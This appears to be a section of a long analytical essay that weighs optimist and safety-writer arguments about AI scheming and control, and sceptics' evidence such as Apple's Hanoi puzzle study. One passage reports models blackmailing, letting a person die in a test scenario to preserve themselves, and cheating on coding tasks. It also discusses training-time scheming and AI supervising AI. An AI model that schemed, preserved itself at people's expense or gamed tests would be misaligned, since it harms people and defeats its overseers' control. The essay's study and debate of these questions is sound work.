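Kapoor and colleagues still think that people and organisations set the pace of change in society, but they have become more impatient with those who use this as an excuse. Someone may correctly say that AI won't cure most diseases soon because clinical trials take years. For Kapoor and colleagues, the next question is how to make trials faster and more efficient.

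Their new essay also contains a summary that safety writers could object to. Its chart puts company heads and some critics of the industry, none of them named, in a corner labelled "technological determinism", and the essay says that this view often ignores the obstacles in society. But the AI Futures Project devoted the whole first part of its reply to those obstacles, and a campaigner who asks governments to halt AI development plainly believes that people can decide what happens next.

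## What the AI optimists claimed about control and scheming

Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits outside an AI system to keep it in check. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, the researchers behind the website AI Optimists, rely more on how developers train the system. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do to the brain of a child or an employee. Belrose and Pope wrote one essay on control and another on scheming, and Alex Turner and Matthew Barnett published related essays around the same time. Some safety writers answered claims these four had not made, and the optimists misdescribed some of the arguments they attacked.

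### One per cent, and other limits

*AI is easy to control*, which Pope and Belrose published in late 2023, makes a weaker claim than its title suggests. It puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent and calls this "a tail risk worth considering". It says AI will remain "much more controllable than humans for the foreseeable future". Pope and Belrose expect this to hold for superhuman AI too, because they think each generation of controllable systems will help control the next.

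Pope and Belrose's main argument concerns gradient descent, the standard training method. After each batch of examples, a program works out how a small change to each number in the network would affect the error, then adjusts all the numbers to reduce it. Parents can only reward and punish from outside, yet most children turn out reasonably well. Pope and Belrose argue that developers should do better, since they can also reset a system's memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. They add that human values must be fairly simple, because children learn them within a few years. They therefore expect an AI to learn these values early, before it is capable enough to be dangerous.

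Belrose and Pope's next essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), deals only with scheming. They put the probability of the "spontaneous emergence of scheming in future AI systems" at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning (training by reward), read a draft and published a companion essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024).

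Turner makes a narrower claim. He doubts that a language model will start scheming if developers only make it bigger, train it to predict text and then adjust it lightly with human ratings. He doesn't argue that alignment is easy, and his claim doesn't cover systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. His essay removes one common reason for expecting scheming, but he writes that it "doesn't prove that scheming is impossible". He still worries about states misusing AI, about companies handing decisions to it under competitive pressure, and about people who turn language models into agents and give them huge projects. When a commenter asked about long training on tasks that reward results, Turner replied, "You train for agency, you might well get agency," and agreed that such training might be dangerous.

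In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Barnett argues that GPT-4 made one part of the alignment problem look easier than writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had said it would be. He warns at the start, "I'm not saying that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values." He also doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of forum notes, he grants that an easily aligned GPT-4 doesn't immediately imply that smarter-than-human AI will be easy to align.

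### The counting argument and its parody

Belrose and Pope took the counting argument from *Scheming AIs*, a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. It starts from the range of goals an AI could have and still do well in training. An honest AI needs a fairly specific goal, close to whatever its trainers reward. A schemer can want almost anything, because whatever it wants, it has a reason to please its trainers for now. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than possible non-schemers that do well, and so, other things equal, "we should expect SGD to select a schemer". (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of the training method.)

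Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to overfitting, where researchers already know the answer. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. Consider a network with 10 yes/no inputs and one yes/no answer, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible cases. Training on 512 of them leaves the other 512 answers open, so 2^512 functions fit the training data. About three in a million of these functions get more than 60 per cent of the remaining cases right, and nearly all the rest do roughly as well as a coin toss. If training picked a function at random from those that fit, the network would be useless on new cases. Yet if the right answers follow a simple rule, such as "yes if most of the inputs are yes", trained networks usually do far better than chance.

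The optimists' own example is addition with numbers of up to four digits. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers. It learned to add, even though the functions that fit those 992 sums but fail on most others outnumber the functions that generalize by a ratio too large for standard high-precision software to compute.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training data and close to guessing on everything else, and they lay near the good networks in the space of possible settings. Ordinary training still produced a network that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right.

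Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that you should treat possibilities as equally likely when you know no reason to favour one. It works for dice because people make them so that each face is equally likely. Elsewhere the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If you divide them into scheming and not scheming, for example, the principle gives scheming a probability of 50 per cent. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges, who also attacked the parrots paper, compares the reasoning to that of creationists, who count the possible proteins, note that hardly any of them work, and conclude that evolution could never have found one that does. Evolution doesn't pick proteins at random, and neither does gradient descent pick functions that way.

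Belrose and Pope deny that a trained network has a separate component that holds its goal and drives everything else. If it did, a defender could reply that indifference is still reasonable for goals. Belrose and Pope think a network has many habits that different situations trigger, and that observers sum these up as a "goal". They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program, trained on past cases, rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the first program searches through more plans, they expect it to find silly ones that fool the second, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating, but they don't expect it to blackmail the hospital.

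### Carlsmith's restaurants

Carlsmith had seen an early draft and told Belrose and Pope that they were attacking the version of the argument he relied on less. He calls that version, which concludes that we should expect scheming, "strict" and prefers a "hazy" one. In the hazy version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so without some further story about why training wouldn't produce one, he feels that "the possibility should be getting substantive weight".

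Belrose and Pope present the strict version of the counting argument first, but they also quote the hazy version and say that Carlsmith finds it more compelling. They then build a hazy argument for overfitting and say that it fails too. So they don't make a weak man of the counting argument by treating the strict version as the only one. But they go too far when they claim to have surveyed the main arguments for scheming. Carlsmith replied that his report also contains two arguments about the path that training takes. In one, an AI picks up a goal that only roughly matches what its trainers reward, then realises that it can protect this goal by playing along. Belrose and Pope had some excuse, since Carlsmith also wrote that some version of the counting argument "undergirds" most of the other arguments for scheming.

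Carlsmith responded to the parody by asking the optimists to imagine that Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. Knowing nothing else, you would think he very probably ate at a Chinese restaurant. Then you learn that the week before, Bob could choose from a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. Counting the options would have misled you about the golf, but it is still a sensible way to guess the restaurant. Carlsmith likewise thinks it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had tried large networks, and that the fact that it didn't appear doesn't by itself make scheming improbable.

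The analogy works only if Bob's taste in leisure is no evidence of his taste in food. Belrose and Pope can reply that overfitting and scheming both depend on how networks behave in new situations, so evidence about one is evidence about the other. Carlsmith anticipated this reply and asked what exactly training is supposed to favour. If it favours networks that act the same way in new situations as in training, it may favour a schemer, because a schemer pursues the same hidden goal in both. He granted that his argument wasn't rigorous and said that real evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh it. He also thanked Belrose and Pope for writing the essay, and wrote that it would be "super good news" if the arguments for scheming all turned out to be bogus.

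### Functions or settings

Other defenders said that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who had presented a counting argument, agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but wrote that the arguments he liked "are and always have been about parameterizations rather than functions". A parameterization is one complete setting of all the numbers in a network, and many different settings can produce the same function.

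This changes the result completely, as the 10-input example shows. Suppose a program is a string of 2,000 binary digits, a simple rule takes 20 digits to write down, and an arbitrary list of 1,024 answers takes 1,024 digits. The remaining digits can have any value.

- The simple rule leaves 1,980 digits free, so 2^1,980 programs implement it.
- Each arbitrary list leaves 976 digits free, so 2^976 programs implement it. Since 2^512 such lists fit the training data, they account for 2^1,488 programs in all.

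The simple rule is now ahead by a factor of 2^492, although there are still far more functions that overfit. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will generalise, so the parody's conclusion is no longer false.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on AI modelled on the brain, thinks schemers still outnumber other AIs in a count of this kind. An AI's goal could be aardvarks, abacuses or anything else in the dictionary, and each can be described about as briefly as helpfulness. Training can't remove these goals, he argues, because a clever AI with any of them would give the right answers for the time being. After reading this, one LessWrong reviewer sharply lowered a very high rating of the essay by Belrose and Pope. But Byrnes assumes an AI that can already deceive its trainers. He agreed that if such scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments provide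 "negligible evidence".

Turner doubted that anyone could carry out the corrected count, because it requires estimating what share of all possible settings leads to scheming. According to Turner, Hubinger himself agreed that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to do this. If so, the parody doesn't refute the corrected argument, but nobody can use that argument to determine whether scheming is likely.

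The evidence on the charge of misreading partly supports each side. One commenter said he had told both Turner and Pope, while their essays were still drafts, that Hubinger didn't mean functions, so they could have said this in print from the start. But the commenter made a possible exception for Carlsmith's report, which Belrose and Pope were quoting. Hubinger's "always" is also too strong. In an earlier question-and-answer session, he said that by "model space" he usually meant either the settings or the functions, and that the two matched up pretty closely. Readers therefore had a basis for thinking he was counting functions.

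The argument is still in use. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) states its general form as a claim about what to expect "absent any strong reason" to expect otherwise. Writers who leave out that condition misstate Carlsmith's plea for caution as a prediction.

The optimists' wording contributed to some of the misstatements. A commenter who agreed that the counting argument was weak objected to the words "no evidence" in the title, and Belrose answered that they were a fair way to describe a negligible amount of evidence. The title also refers to "AI doom", although the essay covers only scheming, and doom could happen in other ways.

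Turner also misjudged the scope of a claim by Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes reinforcement learning as typically creating a system that tries to maximise its reward. Turner calls this "nonsense" and points out that the method later helped make GPT-4 usable. A commenter replied that Bostrom was writing about systems that act in the world and collect rewards from it. Developers adjusted GPT-4 by having people rate its answers, which is a very different process with the same name.

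### Accurate and inaccurate answers to "AI is easy to control"

Byrnes is much more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose, but he restates their claims accurately in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He quotes their 1 per cent estimate with its surrounding text. He says they mostly address a "narrow question", whether there is an easy technical way to control AI, and he is glad they kept it narrow. He then argues that an easy solution wouldn't be enough, because some people will build an AI that badly wants something, either because they want the same thing, because they think it unethical to make minds that only obey, or just to see what happens. This is an objection to the 1 per cent estimate, which covers every route to disaster, and doesn't address their technical argument.

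Byrnes also asked Pope and Belrose to disavow the essay if the most powerful future systems turn out to be unlike language models. He expects AI that keeps learning as it works, as people do, so the results of an experiment on such a system might no longer hold once it had learned something new. Belrose "flatly" denied that their arguments depended on language models. She wrote that the arguments apply wherever developers adjust a network directly, and that a test can include a period of learning. Byrnes had presented it as "my understanding" that Pope and Belrose expected the most powerful systems to resemble language models, so readers could see that this was his inference, and Belrose could correct it.

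Nate Soares of MIRI posted a quick reaction to the essay, which he said he had only skimmed. Pope and Belrose call AI systems "white boxes", and Soares objected that "there's a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on". (Weights are the numbers inside the network.) Soares had extended a claim about training into a claim about human understanding. Pope answered that understanding was irrelevant. He meant that a training method that can change every weight directly gives more control than rewards and punishments from outside, even if nobody knows how the network works.

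Similarly, when the essay claimed that values are easy to learn, Soares took this to mean that an AI will be able to work out what people want, and replied that it won't necessarily care. According to Pope, the passage was about how early an AI learns values and how readily it comes to base its decisions on them. Soares also raised an objection that does address the essay's argument. He said that a system's good behaviour when it has no real chance to seize power is weak evidence of what it would do if it had one, and that scientists' first theories tend to fail when conditions change that much.

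The term "white box" causes some of the confusion because it means different things in different fields. Byrnes suggests replacing it with two statements that everyone should be able to accept. The first is that it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a language model answered "apple" and not "banana". The second is that developers can inspect and adjust every number in the model, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain.

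Another post on the Effective Altruism Forum widened the claim much further. It treated the essay as a case of optimism in general, and compared it to optimism about whether an unknown mushroom from the woods is safe to eat. But Pope and Belrose had given a list of reasons and a numerical estimate, unlike someone who eats the mushroom without examining it. Belrose replied that "optimism" can simply mean a belief that things will probably turn out well. The post's author accepted this, and had already said that others were better qualified to criticise the specific arguments.

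*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* accuses Pope and Belrose of misrepresenting safety writers. Pope and Belrose write that even if future AI is less controllable than they expect, it will still be easy to give it human values. The post takes "even if" to suggest that safety writers fear an AI that shares human values but escapes control, which hardly any of them do. This reads too much into the phrase, which only introduces a second reason for optimism in case the first one fails.

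The same post makes a better objection to the step from today's AI to superhuman AI. Systems less capable than people can already help supervise one another, but that is weak evidence that they could supervise something much cleverer. Sam Marks, another safety researcher, asked for an argument on this point and called it his biggest disagreement with the optimists. The essay relies on each generation of AI to help supervise the next, which requires systems that aim to keep that supervision working. A generation that is only contained by monitoring and other safeguards, and doesn't share its makers' aims, may do useful work for years and then turn on them once its tasks become too hard for anyone to check.

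### What Barnett said about MIRI

Barnett divides the alignment problem into two tasks. The first is to produce a function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. The second is to make an AI care about that function. He argues that MIRI's writers used to consider both tasks hard, and that GPT-4 has made the first look much easier, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and get a sensible judgement. As evidence of their earlier view, he cites a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" for fiction about AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about.

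Yudkowsky began his reply by rejecting a different claim. He wrote that anyone who thinks his earlier writing shows he expected "it would be hard to get a superintelligence to understand humans" has gone wrong and should start over. Barnett answered that he had never said this, and quoted two passages from the essay where he denied it. He had added the warning at the top after publication, but those passages were in the body. He guessed that Yudkowsky was answering a "stock character" who stood for many earlier critics, and said he sympathised.

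The rest of Yudkowsky's reply is relevant to Barnett's argument. He wrote that MIRI had always talked about getting values into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. Complex values make this harder because there is more to get right. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be part of the machine but were never the obstacle to building it.

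MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes in a footnote, supports both Barnett and Yudkowsky. It says that a system must pursue people's goals as well as be clever enough to work them out. It also says that writing out those goals in full for a machine is "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks. So MIRI did treat specifying goals as a difficulty, and Yudkowsky's "always" overstates his case. This doesn't settle whether GPT-4 removes the difficulty. One commenter pointed out that a short program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this would solve part of the problem. Others answered that a language model built into the AI would know far more about each decision than the stranger would.

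Soares handled his disagreement with Barnett better than he had handled *AI is easy to control*. He admitted that he only partly understood Barnett's point, and tried several times to restate it in his own words. His last version, which Barnett called the closest, was that values had turned out to be easier to extract from human data than Soares once thought, and that this would make one part of alignment easier. By then another commenter had noticed that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people say when you ask them, and MIRI meant what people would want after much longer and better reflection. GPT-4's ability to report what people say doesn't show that it knows what they would want after such reflection.

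### Optimists and pessimists

When Belrose offered Soares a dialogue, she mentioned other people in "the Optimist community". A LessWrong user asked her not to invent tribes. The user wrote that most people who have thought about the dangers of AI belong to neither an optimist nor a pessimist community, and that such names can divide friends. Another user called this objection "playing dumb", arguing that the existing forums were plainly pessimistic and the optimist brand was a reaction to them.

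The first user replied with estimates from well-known people on those forums. In 2019, Rohin Shah had given a 90 per cent chance that AI would be safe without extra effort. Paul Christiano had put the total risk at 10 to 20 per cent, and Scott Alexander at about 33 per cent. All three think survival is more likely than not, although Christiano's risk is still at least ten times the figure that Pope and Belrose give. The labels therefore reflect a real difference in estimates, but the boundary is less sharp than they suggest. They can also refer to either temperament or expectations, and a cheerful person can still expect disaster.

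Pope's career also fits poorly with the idea of two hostile camps. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* quotes him saying that he and others who "do not think we are doomed from AI" wanted to bring their view into the public debate. It also reports that in September 2023 he won the $50,000 first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. His essay argued against the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new areas but its good behaviour doesn't.

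### Blackmail, cheating and the original claims

By 2025 safety writers could point to misbehaviour in real systems. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) discuss six kinds that Yudkowsky and Soares cite in support of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For example, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed, several models chose to let a person die in an invented scenario to preserve themselves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. An estimate of 1 per cent for extinction is compatible with a good deal of bad behaviour, but the cheating counts against the word "easy", because it happened even though the developers had all the access that Pope and Belrose describe. Cheating that training rewarded by accident isn't scheming in Carlsmith's sense. The estimate of 0.1 per cent is more vulnerable, since even one clear case of an AI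 that behaved well in training to protect a goal nobody gave it would be strong evidence against it. Of the six, the Opus 4 case comes closest, and how much it counts depends on whether the model's aims came from training or from the test. Turner's claim may still be true, but it covers less than it did, because developers now train leading models at length on tasks that reward results. Barnett's 2023 claim is hardly affected, because a model that can explain why blackmail is wrong has done the first of his two tasks, even if it fails the second by blackmailing someone anyway.

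Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply that the six kinds of behaviour are rare and look human, not alien. A commenter under their essay answered that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. Barnett and colleagues also write that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, as the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares "would most naturally predict". But they quote Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that a system trained to act friendly will act friendly whatever its underlying goals. Their complaint that such a theory is hard to test is fair, but it doesn't fit well with their claim that one of its predictions has already failed.

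## Sceptics' evidence of model failures and the rebuttals to it

Sceptics cite models' failures at sums, puzzles and everyday questions as evidence of what current methods can't do. Safety writers usually reply that a newer model gets the same question right. That refutes a sceptic who said that no such model could ever answer it. But many sceptics mean that models of this kind are unreliable and will keep failing unpredictably, and success on a question that an earlier model failed is weak evidence against that. Safety writers and sceptics have talked past each other on this point at least twice, over a 2025 paper from Apple and over two lists of models' mistakes that the psychologist Gary Marcus published in 2020.

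### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long intermediate steps before answering. They used puzzles instead of published maths problems, which a model may have seen in training. Researchers can also make a puzzle larger without changing its rules.

The best-known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river, where no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

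Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle 25 times per size and model, and allowed up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) per attempt. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions of the same models that answer without reasoning first. On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. On medium ones the reasoning versions did better, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to about zero. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with 5 disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8. Near that point they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help.

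The Apple researchers concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers". They also said their puzzles represent a narrow slice of reasoning tasks. Their title is much less cautious, and so was Marcus. He called the paper "pretty devastating" to large language models in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, published in Communications of the ACM, but added that the argument had a weakness.

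### How long is the answer?

To move N disks, you move the N − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then the largest, then the smaller ones back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1, which gives 2^N − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The last column assumes about 10 tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
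| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The figure of 10 tokens comes from the most widely shared rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research. The original byline, recorded in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Research* (2025), listed "C. Opus" of Anthropic as a co-author. This was the AI model Claude Opus, which Lawsen says did most of the writing. The rebuttal's three main objections are that the longest answers don't fit within the models' output limits, that the scoring program can't tell a model that fails from one that stops early, and that some of the river puzzles have no solution.

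The objection about length is right for 13 disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those sizes. It doesn't explain the failures at 8 disks, where the answer takes up about 4 per cent of the allowance. The models also made mistakes well before they could have run out of room. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 at 8 disks, and within the first 100 or so moves at 10 disks.

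Lawsen's first version had seemed to explain these failures too. It assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves at every step, so the length of the output grows with the square of the number of moves. A model would then run out of tokens at 6 or 7 disks, close to where the failures began. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. In the second version, Lawsen drops the assumption, admits that the collapse comes "well before these theoretical limits", and argues instead that the models decide to stop.

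There is some evidence for that. Lawsen quotes a model that broke off with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawrence Chan reran the Hanoi test for a LessWrong post, *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. From 9 disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct procedure, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working it out. This probably explains why the models wrote less reasoning on the largest puzzles, which the Apple team had found counterintuitive. Researchers have since begun to study the habit, and *Lost in Context* (2026) calls it "context anxiety". But Chan describes it only from 9 disks upwards, so it may not explain why the collapse starts at 7 or 8.

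### Rivers and jealous husbands

Lawsen is right that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. It is less clear that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple ever posed that version. The main text of their paper gave a boat of three for the larger groups, but one of Chan's readers found a line in the original appendix that limited this boat to five pairs or fewer. Chan agreed that this was the more natural reading. The Apple researchers have since dropped the cases with six or more pairs, explaining that a boat for four changes the structure of the problem.

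The models had mostly failed long before that. With three pairs the shortest solution has only 11 crossings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't find it. The answer is short and the puzzle is solvable, so Lawsen's objections about output limits and impossible puzzles don't apply here.

Chan's explanation is that the Hanoi procedure fixes every move, while the river puzzle requires a search. But a footnote to Chan's post contains some of the best evidence for the sceptics. Models seemed to do much better on the three-pair river puzzle when Chan used its familiar names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals". Sometimes they gave the right answer even though their written reasoning hadn't reached it, which suggests they had memorised it. If a model fails when the husbands are renamed as actors, it hasn't learned to solve the puzzle in general.

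### A joke that people took seriously

Lawsen soon explained that the rebuttal had been a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that he had intended it "as obvious satire", learned that people in the field regularly review conference submissions of about this quality, and then "realised I'd messed up". The Decoder reported that the joke was full of errors and that Lawsen was surprised by how many people took it seriously. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, complained that many people were still circulating it as a real refutation.

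Marcus was right to complain, but Lawsen's joke rebuttal did contain valid objections. Apple's team withdrew the cases it had attacked, those with too many disks and those with too many pairs. Lawsen corrected the rebuttal's worst mistake, but *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated it in October 2025, stating that the tokens needed for the Tower of Hanoi grow "approximately quadratically".

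### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

In a small test, Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and several got it right with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits there were too few trials for good statistics, but nobody in the dispute seems to doubt the result. The Apple researchers themselves say such programs are probably in the training data.

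Both sides accept that the models know the procedure but can't reliably carry it out by hand at length. They disagree about whether carrying it out is part of reasoning, much as Lewiński's job candidate and the committee disagreed about what counts as a book. Shojaee and colleagues compare the test to a maths exam in which students have to integrate by hand. Chan admits to being almost certainly unable to write out 1,023 moves without a slip, and adds, "By the paper's logic, I lack 'generalizable reasoning.'" Readers can see that this is Chan's inference and not something the Apple team wrote.

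Chan is less careful in saying that Apple's researchers claim language models "cannot 'reason'". The researchers claimed that reasoning fails on puzzles beyond a certain size, and they reported that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles. Still, Chan quotes their more cautious sentence near the top of the post, says the paper is not unusually bad, and puts most of the blame on people who hyped it.

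In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus answered the common objections, including some that Chan also made. He thinks it doesn't matter that people make mistakes too, because people build computers to do what people can't. He grants that the objection about length is partly true and that the Apple team should have dealt with it, but points out that 8 disks need only 255 moves. He sees the success with code as a victory for "neurosymbolic" AI, which he had recommended for years and which combines neural networks with explicit symbols such as program code.

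Marcus's best argument is about reliability. The models succeeded at 6 disks, giving "the illusion of mastery", but failed by 8, so anyone who relies on such a system has to test it on every new task and size. Chan asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when chatbots already come with tools for running code. This is a good reason to care less about Marcus's claim, but it doesn't show the claim is false.

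Marcus goes too far when he asks why anyone would trust a system that fails at Hanoi to get molecular biology right. His argument depends on the assumption that a system which fails at an easy task will fail at harder ones. Apple's results count against this, since Claude could make 31 correct moves in one puzzle but not 11 in another. Language models have since solved important open problems in mathematics, so failure at Hanoi has proved a poor guide to what they can do elsewhere.

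### A small error rate looks like a collapse

A model's accuracy can fall suddenly without a sudden failure of reasoning. If a model is equally likely to slip at every move, doubling the number of moves squares its success rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of its 8-disk puzzles, which on this assumption means it got about 99.3 per cent of its moves right. A 9-disk puzzle takes about twice as many moves, so the model's success rate should drop to 0.182 × 0.182, or roughly 3 per cent. Apple's researchers report that it collapsed at 9 disks.

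*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. It asked models for only the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle and shuffled the disks' labels so that memorised solutions wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a build-up of small random errors. Shojaee and colleagues had already rejected a related explanation because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they turned off the randomness in how it picks words, but a model can make mistakes without that randomness. However, a steady error rate fits one of their results badly, because Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

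If slips are the problem, breaking the task up should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that makes many separate calls to language models. It solved a 20-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. That is hard to reconcile with a fundamental barrier, at least for systems built out of language models. But the paper also calls the reliability of a single model "fundamentally limited", because enough steps will almost surely produce an error.

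Newer models working alone still have this weakness. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle, and again found a sharp collapse at Hanoi once the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of the disks. No comparable results have turned up for the stronger models released later in 2026. Apple's main observation therefore also holds for these two models, but its suggestion of a fundamental barrier to reasoning looks weaker than it did, and the rebuttals weakened the claim of a "knockout blow" more than they weakened the paper's measurements.

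### Two trophies and a glass of juice

The older dispute is about much simpler questions. In January 2020 Marcus published a list of prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. When a prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. In one prompt, someone with a cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

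Marcus treated GPT-2 as a huge experiment on whether a system with little built-in knowledge can learn to understand the world from data alone. "So far it has failed", he wrote, and called this a clear sign that it was time to "consider investing in different approaches". Marcus and Davis wrote of GPT-3 that "you can never really trust what it says".

Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, responded in his June 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet*. He had bet a reader that image generators would soon stop making silly mistakes, and he used Marcus's lists of GPT-2 and GPT-3 failures as evidence. The latest version of GPT-3 correctly answered five to seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking is, and scored 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that an earlier GPT-3 had failed. Alexander stressed that this "doesn't mean Marcus is wrong", since a stupid chatbot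 can also get slightly less stupid without becoming intelligent.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly. But the lists were meant to illustrate general weaknesses, such as poor reasoning about physical objects and other people, and Marcus thought these remained. He cared about "the replicability of the general phenomena", not of the particular prompts. He offered to bet that, with open access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find plenty of new failures within a day. A claim about general weaknesses is harder to test than Bender and Koller's forecast about "three plus five", which a single correct sum could refute.

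### Who chose the questions?

Davis and Marcus also found a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander had retested only questions that an earlier model got wrong, so the test could show improvement but not deterioration. Davis and Marcus reran the whole set in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022).

| Test | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 in 2020, by Davis and Marcus | full set, 157 runs | 45% right |
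| Newer GPT-3 in 2022, by Davis and Marcus | full set, 80 runs | 50% right |
| Newer GPT-3 in 2022, by Alexander | 6 earlier GPT-3 failures | 4.5 right |
| GPT-4 in 2023, by a LessWrong author | the 15 prompts Alexander had quoted | 15 right |

GPT-3's answer to one question got worse. The question was how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join. GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020, but answered five in 2022.

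This kind of selection can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time. It will get about 50 wrong, and if you ask it only those 50 again, it will get about 25 right, although the model hasn't changed. A score of 4.5 out of 6 is better than half, but six questions is a very small sample.

The full set also has problems. The difference between 45 and 50 per cent could easily be chance with so few runs. Davis and Marcus also noted that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers, which the totals don't show. They had disclosed in 2020 that they designed the questions to be hard and dropped an unrecorded number that a game running on a version of GPT-3 had answered sensibly. This made failure easy to see, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. Alexander's selection was skewed the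 other way, towards questions that made progress easy to see.

### "Prove" and "provide evidence"

Alexander's first post summarised the 2020 essay on GPT-2 as saying that the model had failed the test, "proving that something more is necessary". The follow-up post went further, and Marcus quotes it in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* as saying that "GPT's failures prove that purely statistical AI is a dead end", which he calls a straw man. Marcus objected that a scientist weighs evidence, and that the essay had referred to "counter-evidence" and to a sign that researchers should consider alternatives.

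Marcus was right about the wording. The sentence in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* now says that the failures "provide evidence", so Alexander seems to have corrected it. But the post still has Marcus concluding that nothing like GPT "will ever be able to imitate the brain", which is also stronger than anything in the passage it quotes. The correction created another problem, because the post now says Marcus "failed to provide evidence" at all, which is harder to defend than saying he hadn't proved the point.

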